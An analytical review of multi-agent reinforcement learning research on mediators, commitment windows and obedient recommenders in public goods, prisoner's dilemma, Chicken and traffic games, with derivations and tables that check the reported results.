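The mixture of rewards shows how delicate this balance is. If the mediator contributes for one member of a coalition of two, that member loses 1/3 and the other two agents gain 2/3 each. Leaving aside the small effect of λ, the mediator's objective changes by

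−1/3 + 2/3 − μ × 2/3

which is zero when the weight μ on the outsider's reward is 0.5. With a lower weight the mediator should always contribute, and with a higher one it should never do so. It can therefore settle at 0.75 only if the weight stays close to 0.5, and only the agents' own behaviour can keep it there. If the mediator contributes too often, refusing becomes profitable and the weight rises. If it contributes too rarely, joining becomes more profitable and the weight falls.

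The mediator nevertheless came close to the right probabilities. Averaged over ten training runs, it contributed with probability 0.774 for a coalition of two and 0.996 for a coalition of three, compared with 0.993 and 0.999 for the naive mediator. Ivanov and colleagues found this precision surprising and attributed it to the agents, which start exploiting the mediator as soon as it deviates from the right probability.

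At the learned value of 0.774, refusing to delegate is not worthwhile, given how often the other agents delegated. Their average opt-in rate was 0.916, and at that rate refusing is worthwhile only if the mediator contributes with a probability above about 0.78. When one of the other two stays out, an agent that also refuses gets nothing, whereas by joining it can form a coalition of two and earn 0.26. If both others always delegated, 0.774 would be slightly too high, because an agent that refused would get 1.03.

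### Ten and 25 agents

Ivanov and colleagues derive the probability of 0.75 only for three agents, but the same reasoning works for any group. If all agents but one delegate and the mediator contributes for each with probability p, the last agent expects (n/N) × (N − 1) × p outside and n − 1 inside. The two are equal when

p = N(n − 1) / (n(N − 1))

This gives 0.56 for the group of ten (n = 2) and 0.83 for the group of 25 (n = 5). The constrained mediator must stay at or below these values when one agent is missing.

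The results for all three groups are below. Rewards run from 0, when nobody contributes, to 1, when everybody does.

| | N = 3, n = 2 | N = 10, n = 2 | N = 25, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without a mediator | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Naive mediator** | | | |
| Reward | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Opt-in rate | 0.658 | 0.159 | 0.121 |
| How often it contributes for its members | 0.985 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
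| **Constrained mediator** | | | |
| Reward | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Opt-in rate | 0.916 | 0.961 | 0.933 |
| How often it contributes for its members | 0.959 | 0.858 | 0.817 |

With three agents, the naive mediator produced almost exactly the predicted outcome, in which two-thirds of the agents delegate and the group earns two-thirds of the possible reward. These results suggest that the same agent stayed out throughout a run. If each agent had instead delegated at random about two-thirds of the time, coalitions of two or three would have formed less reliably, and the reward would have been only about 0.58.

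The constrained mediator achieved a higher opt-in rate with ten agents than with three, but a lower reward. A likely reason is that all agents delegate at the same time less often in the larger group. If agents decide independently, three agents with an opt-in rate of 0.916 all delegate 77% of the time, while ten agents with a rate of 0.961 all do so 67% of the time. Whenever an agent doesn't delegate, the mediator has to hold back the others' contributions to deter free-riding. In a large group, a few agents that still experiment with refusing can therefore reduce the reward of all the others.

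The figures for 25 agents are slightly inconsistent. Every contribution adds the same amount to the group's total, so the normalised reward is the share of agents that contribute, which should be close to the opt-in rate multiplied by the mediator's contribution rate. The product is 0.82 for ten agents, which agrees with the reported reward, but 0.76 for 25 agents, where the reported reward is 0.817. Contributions by agents that refused the mediator could explain the difference only if about four in five of them contributed, although contributing on one's own is always a loss. Alternatively, the ten runs may have differed widely. For example, the averages would fit nine runs in which every agent delegated and one in which few did and the mediator contributed nothing. Ivanov and colleagues report no measure of variation between runs that could be used to check this.

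### Why the naive mediator failed in larger groups

A coalition of k members gains by contributing only if k is larger than N/n, because each contribution of 1 returns a total of k × n/N to the members. The coalition therefore needs at least two members in the smallest group and at least six in each of the two larger ones.

| | N = 3, n = 2 | N = 10, n = 2 | N = 25, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss to an agent that contributes alone | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
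| Reward per agent if everyone contributes | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest coalition that gains | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| The same as a share of the group | 67% | 60% | 24% |
| Observed opt-in rate with the naive mediator | 66% | 16% | 12% |

A coalition of exactly six is an equilibrium with the naive mediator in both larger groups. Each member earns 0.2 and would earn nothing if it left, provided that the mediator then withholds for the remaining five, who would only break even by contributing. Each outsider earns 1.2 and would earn 0.4 by joining. This equilibrium implies opt-in rates of 60% and 24%. The observed rates were far lower and the mediator hardly ever contributed, so agents in the larger groups seldom had a working coalition to free-ride on. Such free-riding does account for the result with three agents.

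One possible explanation is that the agents never discovered a large enough coalition. Early in training, a bonus for unpredictable behaviour keeps them trying all three actions, so each delegates about a third of the time. With ten agents, six or more then delegate in only about 8% of games, which gives the mediator little chance to learn that contributing on behalf of six agents is worthwhile. With 25 agents, however, six or more delegate in about 89% of games, so a failure to discover the coalition cannot fully explain that case.

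The incentives during learning may explain more. An agent that joins as the sixth member gains 0.2. If six or more others have already joined, it loses 0.8 by joining, because the coalition would have contributed without it. Delegating therefore raises an agent's expected payoff only if the agent is more than four times as likely to be the sixth member as to be a later one. With 25 agents that each delegate a third of the time, an agent that joins has an 8% chance of being the sixth member and an 86% chance of being a later one. Once the mediator contributes for large coalitions, every agent has a strong reason to leave, and all of them can learn this at about the same time. The coalition may then shrink well below six before any agent learns that its own membership matters.

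Agents have little reason to return after such a collapse. The mediator withholds for small coalitions, so delegating and withholding bring nearly the same reward, and no single agent can restore cooperation. At the start, an untrained mediator gives agents even less reason to delegate. If it contributes at random half the time, delegating lowers an agent's reward by 0.4 compared with withholding in the larger groups, but only by about 0.17 in the group of three.

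The constrained mediator also started untrained, and large coalitions among ten agents were just as rare for it, yet it succeeded. Its constraints probably helped during learning as well as at the end. They discourage the mediator from contributing at its members' expense and reduce what an agent gains by leaving a large coalition. Ivanov and colleagues similarly note that agents discover the benefits of joint delegation more easily if partial coalitions are also attractive. However, they report only the final policies. Opt-in rates during training would show whether the large coalitions formed and then collapsed or never worked at all.

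### The effect of group size

The three groups differ in more than size. Ten agents face a sharper conflict of interest than three, with n at 2 for both. The loss from contributing alone is the same with 10 agents as with 25, and in both groups a profitable coalition needs at least six members, which is a much smaller share of 25 than of 10. The reward from full cooperation is also four times as large with 25 agents. The experiment shows that the constrained mediator works in three quite different games, but not how its performance would change if only the number of agents changed.

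Larger groups are also harder for the training method to handle. With one agent missing, the weight on the outsider's reward has to reach about 4 in the group of ten and 19 in the group of 25 before the mediator withholds any contributions, compared with 0.5 in the group of three, because each contribution benefits many members and only one outsider. The single weight per agent must also work for coalitions of every size. With ten agents, a weight of 4 suits a coalition of nine, but a weight of 1.5 on each of the two outsiders would be enough for a coalition of eight. A mediator trained with the higher weight would withhold all eight members' contributions, even if a milder response would be enough.

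Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, separate group size from profitability. They had people play a public goods game in groups of 4, 8 or 12 and chose the payoffs so that, at every size, a coalition was profitable only if it included at least half the group. Players first said whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute. Those who were willing then voted, and the commitment took effect only if the vote was unanimous.

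Coalitions formed in groups of four but almost never in groups of eight or twelve. When everyone was willing to join, group size made no difference to the vote, but the larger groups almost always had someone who was unwilling. Coalitions that lacked only a few people usually failed because someone voted against them. Most players were prepared to go ahead without the missing few, but a minority strongly objected to the inequality, and a larger coalition was more likely to include an objector. Learning agents that care only about their own reward would not have this objection, but they would also find it harder to cooperate in larger groups if the benefits depended on everyone's consent.

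In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) varied the number of learning agents and kept the multiplier at 1.5. They used no mediator. Each agent proposed an action for itself, saw the joint plan and decided whether to commit to it. The plan was binding only if everyone committed, so no agent could refuse and still benefit from an agreement among the others.

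| Number of agents | Agreement rate | Total reward | Highest possible total | Contributors implied by the total | Fewest contributors who all gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 3.659 | 5 | 7.3 | 7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method scales well because agreement stayed above 99%, but total reward fell from nearly 100% of the maximum with two or three agents to 80% with five and 73% with ten. Each contribution adds 0.5 to the total, so the average number of contributors can be calculated. For every group size, it is close to the smallest number at which all the contributors still gain. With five agents, for example, four contribute and get 0.2 each, while the fifth contributes nothing and gets 1.2. The four are still better off accepting this plan than rejecting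 it. Requiring unanimous consent thus stopped agents from free-riding outside an agreement, but not within it. The constrained mediator prevents this because it uses the same probability of contributing for all its members.

A group might try to attract members by asking less of them. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm) tested this with people. Few players joined when members had to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole, which is the naive mediator's rule. Requiring only a fraction of that amount did not attract more players, although theory predicted it would. More players did join when each member proposed a minimum contribution and all had to contribute at least the lowest amount proposed.

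The constrained mediator also has its members contribute less, but only while the coalition is incomplete. An agent that completes the coalition therefore causes everyone else to contribute more, which gives it a reason to join that a general reduction in contributions would not. Dannenberg and colleagues did not test such a rule, so their results do not show whether people would respond to it as the learning agents did.

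### An agent the mediator would sacrifice

In the public goods game, members of a full coalition already get as much as equal treatment allows, so the mediator can make joining worthwhile only by reducing what outsiders get. Ivanov and colleagues designed another game to test the opposite case, in which the mediator has to treat a member better. They added a third action to a prisoner's dilemma. The second agent can sacrifice its own payoff to give the first agent 5 (in each cell, the first agent's payoff stands first):

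| Second agent's action | Payoffs if the first agent defects | Payoffs if the first agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Cooperate | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Sacrifice | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |

The highest total payoff is 5, which the group reaches only if the second agent gets nothing. A naive mediator therefore chooses that outcome whenever both agents delegate. But the second agent can secure 1 by refusing to delegate and defecting, so it has no reason to delegate.

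The agents behaved accordingly in the experiment, which again averaged 50 runs. The naive mediator's policy was to sacrifice the second agent 85% of the time if both delegated, and the second agent delegated only 0.2% of the time. The first agent delegated 61% of the time, but this high rate means little because the mediator defected on behalf of a lone delegator and the first agent got the same reward whether it delegated or not.

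The incentive-compatibility constraint requires the mediator to give the second agent an average reward of at least 1. Mutual cooperation gives that agent 2 and sacrifice gives it 0, so the best policy that meets the constraint is to choose each half the time, for an expected total reward of 4.5. An extra weight of 0.5 on the second agent's reward brings the mediator to this policy, because mutual cooperation then counts for 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, the same as sacrifice.

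The constrained mediator learned to choose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and sacrifice 40% of the time. The agents delegated at rates of 0.995 and 0.982, and the average total was about 4.35. The mediator chose both agents' actions jointly, so it could switch between the two outcomes without mixing actions from each. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the extra share of mutual cooperation as an additional incentive for the second agent to delegate, since it would otherwise be indifferent between delegating and defecting.

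They also describe the constrained mediator as fair, in the sense that no member has a lower expected reward than it would get on its own. This is a weak standard. Under the learned policy, the expected reward is about 3.2 for the first agent and 1.2 for the second. If the mediator always chose mutual cooperation, both would get 2 and would still have reason to delegate, but the total would be lower. The constraint ensures that the second agent gains enough to join, and maximising total reward gives most of the remaining benefit to the first.

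## How long an agent's consent binds

An agent that delegates in a one-step game gives up control of one action. In a longer game, the designer must also decide how soon the agent may change its mind. Ivanov and colleagues call the number of time steps for which one decision to delegate binds the agent the commitment window, k. They tested mediators in a two-step prisoner's dilemma and a ten-turn public goods game, with k set to either one step or the whole game. The longer window raised total reward in every comparison, but it also took away most of the agents' chances to defect.

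### What the window restricts

At every k-th step, an agent chooses whether to delegate to the mediator or play for itself. Either choice holds for the next k steps, so the agent can neither leave nor join the mediator during that time.

The length of the window also changes what the mediator must offer. With k = 1, the mediator must meet both constraints at every step, and Ivanov and colleagues call it ex-post. With a window of several steps (interim) or the whole episode (ex-ante), it only has to meet them over the full window. A mediator that has an agent give up 1 now for 2 at the next step fails the constraints when k = 1 but meets them when k = 2. Neither experiment used a window between one step and the whole episode.

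### A sacrifice in the first of two steps

The second step of the two-step game is the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 2. The first step differs in one cell (the first agent's payoff stands first):

| First step | Second agent defects | Second agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| First agent defects | 0, 0 | 7, −5 |
| First agent cooperates | −5, 7 | −1, 4 |

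Mutual cooperation still has the highest total payoff, 3, but it gives the first agent −1. A naive mediator cooperates in both steps whenever both agents delegate. With k = 1, the first agent should therefore refuse to delegate in the first step and delegate in the second. With k = 2, it should delegate at the start, because −1 + 2 is better than the 0 it gets from mutual defection.

The agents learned this. Averaged over 50 training runs, the first agent delegated in the first step with probability 0.013 when k = 1 and 0.991 when k = 2. The second agent delegated more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. As in the game with the sacrifice, the second agent's high rate means little when k = 1, because the mediator defected for a lone delegator.

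| | First agent's total | Second agent's total | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k = 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| k = 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The longer window raises the total payoff by 3 but lowers the first agent's payoff by 1. That agent accepts the two-step deal because the alternative is no deal, though it would be better off if it could decide at each step. Whoever sets k therefore influences how the agents divide the gains, even though each agent is free to refuse.

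The longer window works in this game because it stops an agent from skipping the first step and joining for the second. It doesn't need to stop agents from leaving, because none of them wants to. Once the first agent has made its sacrifice, it gets 2 by staying and 0 by leaving. If it could leave but not join late, it would still delegate at the start and stay, whereas if it could join late but not leave, it would refuse at the start and collect 2. A mediator that kept a record of refusals could have the same effect with k = 1, by declining to cooperate in the second step with an agent that had skipped the first.

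Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect without a mediator. In their 16-step game, an agent can give up 1 so that the other gains 2, and no other combination of actions gives either agent anything. The agents normally agree on one step at a time, and they earn zero because no one-step agreement benefits both. Agents that could commit to several steps at once learned to take turns, and each gained 1 over every two steps.

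### The ten-turn public goods game

Each agent starts with an endowment of 1. In every turn, it either contributes half of its current endowment or keeps everything. The rules multiply and share out the contributions as in the one-step game. With e_i as agent i's endowment and c_i equal to 1 if it contributes, the new endowment is

e_i − c_i × e_i/2 + (n/N) × (sum of c_j × e_j/2 over all agents j)

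Agents carry their endowments into the next turn, so the gains compound. Ivanov and colleagues used n = 2 for three agents and n = 5 for ten. With n = 2, full contribution multiplies every endowment by 1.5 each turn and by about 57.7 over the game. With n = 5, it triples endowments each turn, and they reach 59,049 by the end.

The conference version by Ivanov and colleagues gives these averages over ten training runs:

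| | N = 3, k = 1 | N = 3, k = 10 | N = 10, k = 1 | N = 10, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without a mediator | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Naive mediator** | | | | |
| Reward | 0.145 | 0.963 | 0.0 | 0.788 |
| Opt-in rate | 0.667 | 0.991 | 0.079 | 0.852 |
| How often it contributes for its members | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.159 | 0.932 |
| **Constrained mediator** | | | | |
| Reward | 0.478 | 0.986 | 0.729 | 0.787 |
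| Opt-in rate | 0.8 | 0.995 | 0.898 | 0.907 |
| How often it contributes for its members | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.945 | 0.941 |

The rewards match the average final endowment divided by the endowment under full contribution. For example, three agents that never contribute score 1/57.7, or 0.017. Ivanov and colleagues remark that even a constrained mediator with a whole-game window did not get all ten agents to delegate. The reward in that case was 0.787 and the opt-in rate was 0.907, compared with 0.729 and 0.898 for the one-turn window.

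With ten agents, either the constraints or the long window alone raises the reward from zero to between 0.73 and 0.79, and adding the constraints to the long window brings no further gain. With three agents, the long window raises the reward much more than the constraints do.

### Why small losses of cooperation cost so much

In the one-step game, the group's reward falls in proportion to the number of agents that withhold. Here, a missing contribution also reduces what agents can contribute in later turns. If agents holding a share s of the group's wealth contribute in every turn, total wealth grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)s/2 each turn. Over ten turns, this gives the following rewards:

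| Share of wealth whose owners contribute | One-step game | Ten turns, n = 2 | Ten turns, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 67% | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

With three agents, the naive mediator's opt-in rate of 0.667 would give a reward of 0.31 if the agents took turns staying out. The reported reward is less than half that, and is exactly what would result if one agent stayed out for all ten turns. In that case, the two members would finish with 4.7 each, and the outsider would finish with 15.7, or 63% of the group's wealth, without ever contributing.

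The constrained mediator's result with k = 1 is harder to interpret. An opt-in rate of 0.8 gives a reward of about 0.50 if all three agents stay out equally often. But if four of the ten runs reached full cooperation and the other six had a permanent free-rider, the average opt-in rate would also be 0.8 and the reward would be 0.49. Both rewards are close to the reported 0.478, so we cannot tell from the averages alone whether the mediator partly succeeds in every run or succeeds completely in some and makes no difference in others.

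The ten-agent averages are hard to reconcile with each other, as are those for 25 agents in the one-step game. With the constrained mediator and k = 1, the reported reward is 0.729, but the opt-in and contribution rates imply only about 0.35 if the rates were the same in every run. Again, the runs may have differed widely, or agents who did not opt in may have contributed.

### The free-rider's mistake

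The permanent free-rider in the three-agent game finished with 15.7, but it could have earned 57.7 by delegating throughout. If the other two always delegate and the mediator always contributes for them, its best plan is to delegate for nine turns and refuse in the tenth, which gives it 64.1.

This is because the other agents reinvest what they receive. When the third agent contributes, it immediately loses one-sixth of its endowment, while each of the others gains one-third of that endowment. They contribute half of this gain in the next turn, which returns two-ninths of the original endowment to the third agent, more than it lost. The third agent therefore gains by contributing in every turn but the last.

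This was hard for the agents to learn. Each one observes only its own endowment and the turn number. When it contributes, it sees a smaller endowment than it would otherwise have had, but not the increase in everyone else's. With k = 1, the learning rule estimates the value of each decision from the immediate reward plus a prediction of future reward based on that limited observation. The benefit arrives a turn later, and the rule will tend to credit it to the wrong decision.

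With k = 10, the learning rule credits the decision to delegate with all the rewards of the next ten turns. Ivanov and colleagues changed the rule this way because a member decides again only after k steps. Moving from k = 1 to k = 10 therefore changes both how long agents are bound and how well they can learn the value of delegating, so some of the improvement may come from better learning.

The constrained mediator may have failed to correct the free-rider for a related reason. Its critic receives every agent's endowment during training and could correctly estimate that joining was already worthwhile in most turns. The constraint on outsiders would then seem to be satisfied, so training would not push the mediator to withhold contributions from an incomplete coalition. The mediator did contribute for its members 99.7% of the time. Ivanov and colleagues offer two other explanations: they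 used a single weight per agent for every situation, and a mediator with k = 1 may have too little power.

*M³RL* (2018) also suggests that the best commitment window depends on how quickly results appear. In its experiments, a manager assigns goals and bonuses to worker agents and must keep each contract unchanged for a minimum time, which the researchers varied. A short minimum worked better for collecting resources, and a longer one worked better for crafting items, where an agent's skill takes longer to judge. This commitment binds the manager instead of the workers.

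A longer window also changes the incentives themselves. Suppose all three agents have equal endowments with k turns left, and the other two will delegate for the rest of the game. The third agent's endowment will grow by these factors:

| Turns left | Delegate throughout | Stay out and keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 3.35 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 5.65 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 15.7 |

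An agent choosing between these two plans does better by delegating if the choice binds it for three turns or more. This explains why even the naive mediator succeeded with k = 10. By the same reasoning, a five-turn window should deter this kind of free-riding, but a two-turn window should not.

No window deters an agent from refusing to delegate, contributing on its own for nine turns and keeping everything in the tenth. If the naive mediator kept contributing for the other two, this agent would also finish with 64.1. Agents can miss a profitable deviation, as the permanent free-rider did when it failed to join. What they learn may therefore not be an equilibrium, although Ivanov and colleagues argue that it is one by design, since each agent maximises its own reward and is free to deviate.

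### Is a binding choice still voluntary?

The argument against the long window is that it builds in much of what the experiment is meant to show. With k = 10, no member can defect after the first turn, so nine-tenths of the delegated turns involve no choice. The opt-in rate of 0.995 therefore covers one decision per agent in each game, while the rate of 0.8 with k = 1 covers ten. Fewer decisions also leave fewer chances for an accidental refusal. If each of three agents refuses at 1% of its decisions just because it is still exploring, 97% of games have no refusal when each agent decides once, but only 74% when each decides ten times.

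On the other hand, the agents did agree to be bound, and people make binding agreements for good reason. Without them, *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) explains, agents hesitate to rely on future help that others might withhold. In the two-step game, the first agent's sacrifice makes sense only if cooperation follows. Being able to sign a binding agreement gives an agent an option it would otherwise lack, and it can still refuse.

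The contracts in *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) bind learning agents in the same sense. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, any other can veto it, and once all accept, it stays in force. *Get It in Writing* compares these contracts with gifting, where agents may give each other reward at any step without committing to anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with gifting remained at the selfish outcome, while agents with contracts cooperated fully in groups of two, four and eight.

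These contracts, however, leave agents more freedom than a mediator does, because they fix payments and let each agent choose every action. In the two-agent prisoner's dilemma, a defector must pay the other agent 1.5, which makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other does. An agent that cooperates under such a contract shows at each step that cooperation is in its interest, while an agent bound to a mediator shows this only when it agrees to be bound. The results with k = 10 are therefore good evidence that learning agents will accept a binding arrangement, but they cannot show that cooperation would survive if agents could defect later.

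### A test of leaving mid-episode

To measure what an agent would gain by leaving the mediator early, one could train agents with k = 10 and then let one of them leave partway through its commitment. That agent would need further training with this option, because agents never learn from the steps during which they are bound and so would have no sensible policy for using it. The mediator and the other agents would keep their policies fixed during this training. The agent's increase in reward would be a lower bound on the gain from leaving.

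The experiment should test leaving and late joining separately, because they can have quite different effects, as the two-step game shows. It should also include tasks in which the sacrifice comes last. If the two steps of that game were reversed, the first agent would collect 2 and leave before having to give up 1. Agents with k = 1 would need the same information and ten-turn learning signal as those with k = 10, so that only their freedom to leave differed.

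In the three-agent public goods game, a well-trained agent should leave just before the tenth turn, raising its final endowment from 57.7 to 64.1. The other two would then finish with 44.9 each. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) explains that such a breach is hard to deter because it comes too late for the others to retaliate. They would also have signed even if they had foreseen it, because 44.9 is still far better than the 1 they would have without cooperation. Hiding when the game ends would help. If the chance of another turn is always above 75%, contributing is worthwhile even on the turn that turns out to be the last, as long as the others keep contributing.

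Charging agents a fee to leave would give a more precise measure of how much their cooperation depends on being locked in. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) describes levelled commitment contracts, which let either party withdraw by paying a penalty set in advance. A fee of zero lets an agent leave freely, and a very large one has the same effect as k = 10. The measure would be the lowest fee at which agents stay. For the last turn of the three-agent game, it should be about 6.4, or 11% of what a member earns by staying.

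## Recommendations that agents may refuse

A recommender is a correlation device that suggests actions but leaves every choice to the agents. In a one-step public goods game, it cannot bring about cooperation among selfish agents. It can if the game repeats without a known end, but researchers have hardly tested this with learning agents. The most detailed experiments on learned recommendations use coordination and traffic games. No published study appears to have given agents in Harvest or Cleanup learned advice that they were free to ignore.

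### The obedience condition

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in the 1970s. Let q(a_i, a_−i) be the probability that the device recommends action a_i to agent i and the combination a_−i to the others. Agent i sees only its own suggestion. Obedience requires that, for every agent i, every suggestion a_i and every alternative action b,

Σ q(a_i, a_−i) × [u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(b, a_−i)] ≥ 0, summed over a_−i

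The bracket is what agent i gains by obeying instead of playing b when the others follow their own suggestions.

Advice that agents may refuse is useful in the game of Chicken. Two agents each choose whether to dare or back down. If both back down, they get 2 each. If only one dares, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they get nothing. Without a device, agents that can't tell who should back down may each dare half the time, which gives them 1.5 each on average. A device can instead toss a coin to pick one agent, advise it to dare, and advise the other to back down. Each agent then does better by obeying if the other obeys. The agent advised to back down gets 1 by obeying and 0 by daring, and the agent advised to dare gets 3 by obeying and 2 by backing down. So both obey, and each gets 2 on average.

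The public goods game is different because withholding strictly dominates contributing. An obedient device never recommends an action that another action strictly dominates:

1. If b pays agent i more than a_i whatever the others do, every bracket in the condition is negative.
2. If the device ever recommends a_i, at least one of the probabilities q(a_i, a_−i) is positive and none is negative, so the sum is negative.
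3. This violates the condition, so the device cannot recommend a_i.

With three agents and a multiplier of 2, contributing one unit lowers an agent's own payoff by 1/3 of a unit, whatever the others do. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore for every agent to withhold, so the recommender does not change the equilibrium outcome. Better information or a better learning algorithm would not help, because the proof does not depend on either.

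### Cooperation in a repeated game

Suppose the three agents play the public goods game repeatedly, with probability δ of another round after each one. Everyone can see whether all three contributed. The device recommends contributing until someone withholds, and withholding in every round after that.

An agent that always obeys gets 1 per round, for an expected total of 1/(1 − δ). An agent that withholds gets 4/3 at once and nothing afterwards. Obeying is worthwhile if

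1/(1 − δ) ≥ 4/3, which means δ ≥ 1/4

Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium even if the game lasts only one and a third rounds on average. Contributing still lowers an agent's payoff by 1/3 in the current round, but withholding changes what the device recommends to the others in later rounds. If agents also discount future rewards, δ is the continuation probability multiplied by the discount factor.

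For any group, the same reasoning gives δ ≥ (N − n)/(n(N − 1)). For the three groups in which Ivanov and colleagues tested their mediators, this gives:

| | N = 3, n = 2 | N = 10, n = 2 | N = 25, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest continuation probability for obedience | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Highest probability with which a mediator may contribute if one agent stays out | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The two numbers in each column add up to 1. Both depend only on how an agent's payoff from full cooperation compares with its payoff from free-riding on everyone else. A mediator reduces the free-rider's payoff in the same round, while a recommender can only reduce it in later rounds.

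The threat is credible because withholding is each agent's best action in a single round anyway. Unlike the delegators who used the punishing mediator in Cleanup, the agents don't have to give up reward to carry out the threat.

However, permanent punishment is a poor choice for agents that are still learning. If each of three agents withholds by accident 1% of the time, cooperation ends after about 34 rounds on average. A device could instead recommend withholding for one round and then contributing again. An agent that withholds would gain 1/3 but lose 1 in the next round, so agents would obey only if δ were at least 1/3, compared with 1/4 under permanent punishment. The same accidents would then spoil only about 3% of rounds.

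Agents could follow this plan without a recommender, since repetition makes cooperation worthwhile. The device's recommendation shows them which plan to follow, which is useful because universal withholding is also an equilibrium. But agents that have not yet learned to trust the recommendations take a risk by obeying them, since an agent that contributes while the others ignore the device loses 1/3. An agent loses nothing by delegating to a mediator that withholds for a lone member, so independent learners may find it easier to start delegating than to start obeying.

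### A known last round

The plan fails if the agents know that the game ends after ten rounds. No advice follows the tenth round, so an agent has nothing to lose by withholding in it, and a device whose recommendations the agents will follow must recommend that everyone withhold. Nothing in the tenth round can then reward an agent for contributing in the ninth, so the device must recommend withholding there as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

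It also applies to the ten-turn game of Ivanov and colleagues, where contributing early is worthwhile only because the others reinvest what they receive. If nobody contributes in the tenth turn, a contribution in the ninth won't be reinvested and so isn't worthwhile, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn.

A mediator that acts for its members can respond to a refusal without waiting for a later round. Suppose three agents are in the last round and two of them cooperate. With a recommender, the third agent gets 4/3 by withholding its contribution, because the other two have already contributed by the time anyone can see what it did. With a mediator, the third agent has to decline to delegate before the mediator acts, so the mediator can hold back some of the others' contributions in the same round.

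Learning agents do not reason backwards from the end of a game, so they might cooperate for some time before the plan fails. But an agent that observes the round number can learn to withhold in the last round. Once all the agents have learned this, they can learn to withhold in the second-to-last round too.

### Learning to give obedient advice

Researchers brought correlated equilibrium into reinforcement learning in 2003 with correlated Q-learning. The algorithm estimates every agent's total future reward for each state and combination of actions. It treats these estimates as a payoff table, computes a correlated equilibrium of that table and uses the equilibrium's value to improve the estimates. Most games have several correlated equilibria, so the algorithm needs a rule to choose one, such as the highest total reward or the highest reward for the worst-off agent. Four versions with different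 rules all converged to equilibrium policies in a set of test games. McAleer and colleagues still describe the choice between equilibria as an open question for recommenders.

Correlated Q-learning requires obedience as a constraint when it computes recommendations. Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, instead trained a neural network to give advice and penalised it for advice that agents would gain by refusing. They also allowed for private information by giving each agent a type that affects its rewards and that only it knows, such as a driver's destination.

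The recommender works like a route-planning app. Each agent reports its type once, before the game starts, and may lie. The recommender responds with a complete policy for each agent and takes no further part. All agents can see all the recommended policies, which are deterministic and depend only on the current state and the agents' types.

An agent can exploit such a recommender in two ways. It can report a type, true or false, and then play a different policy from the one it receives. Or it can refuse to report anything and play as it likes. Let U_i be agent i's expected return. Guresti and colleagues define two gains:

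gain from disobeying = max U_i(any report, any policy) − U_i(honest report, recommended policy)

gain from opting out = max U_i(no report, any policy) − U_i(honest report, recommended policy)

In each case, the other agents follow the policies the recommender gives them. False reports and disobedience should be considered together because an agent may lie to get the others to play policies that it can then exploit.

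The recommender was trained to maximize total reward minus a penalty for each gain an agent could make by deviating. Calculating these gains exactly would require training a new exploiter every time the recommender changed. Guresti and colleagues instead trained additional networks alongside the recommender to estimate the reward a deviating agent could get from each action. The recommender incurred a penalty whenever the estimated reward for one of these actions exceeded that for obeying. Each penalty had a weight between 20 and 100, compared with 1 for total reward.

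### Results in matrix and traffic games

Guresti and colleagues built their recommender on top of each of three standard methods of training a team to maximise its total reward. They compared each combination with the method alone, using five training runs.

In the lane-changing game, drivers enter a road in groups and choose between two lanes, one of which has three times the delay of the other. Each driver has a private destination and two opportunities to change lanes, but changing also delays other drivers. In the congestion games, ten drivers choose routes through one of two small road networks, where some roads get slower as more drivers use them.

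| Game | Agents | Total reward compared with the team methods | Gains from disobeying and opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Chicken | 2 | Usually lower | Smaller, especially for disobeying |
| Repeated Stag Hunt | 2 | Usually lower | Smaller |
| Lane-changing | 15 or 30 | Higher with most methods | Smaller, though one team method eventually came close |
| Congestion | 10 | Mixed, with several cases higher | Smaller in every case |

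The recommender thus consistently gave agents less reason to refuse its advice. The payoff tables explain why this reduced total reward in the matrix games. In Chicken, the agents can be risk-averse or risk-taking:

| Agent's type and action | Other backs down | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, backs down | 2 | 1 |
| Risk-averse, dares | 3 | 0 |
| Risk-taking, backs down | 1 | 0 |
| Risk-taking, dares | 3 | 1 |

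In Guresti and colleagues' table, two risk-averse agents play classic Chicken, although they describe that as the game between two risk-takers. For a risk-taker, daring strictly dominates backing down. A recommender whose advice two risk-takers will follow must therefore tell both to dare, which gives them a total of 2. The highest possible total is 3, but it requires one of them to back down and get nothing.

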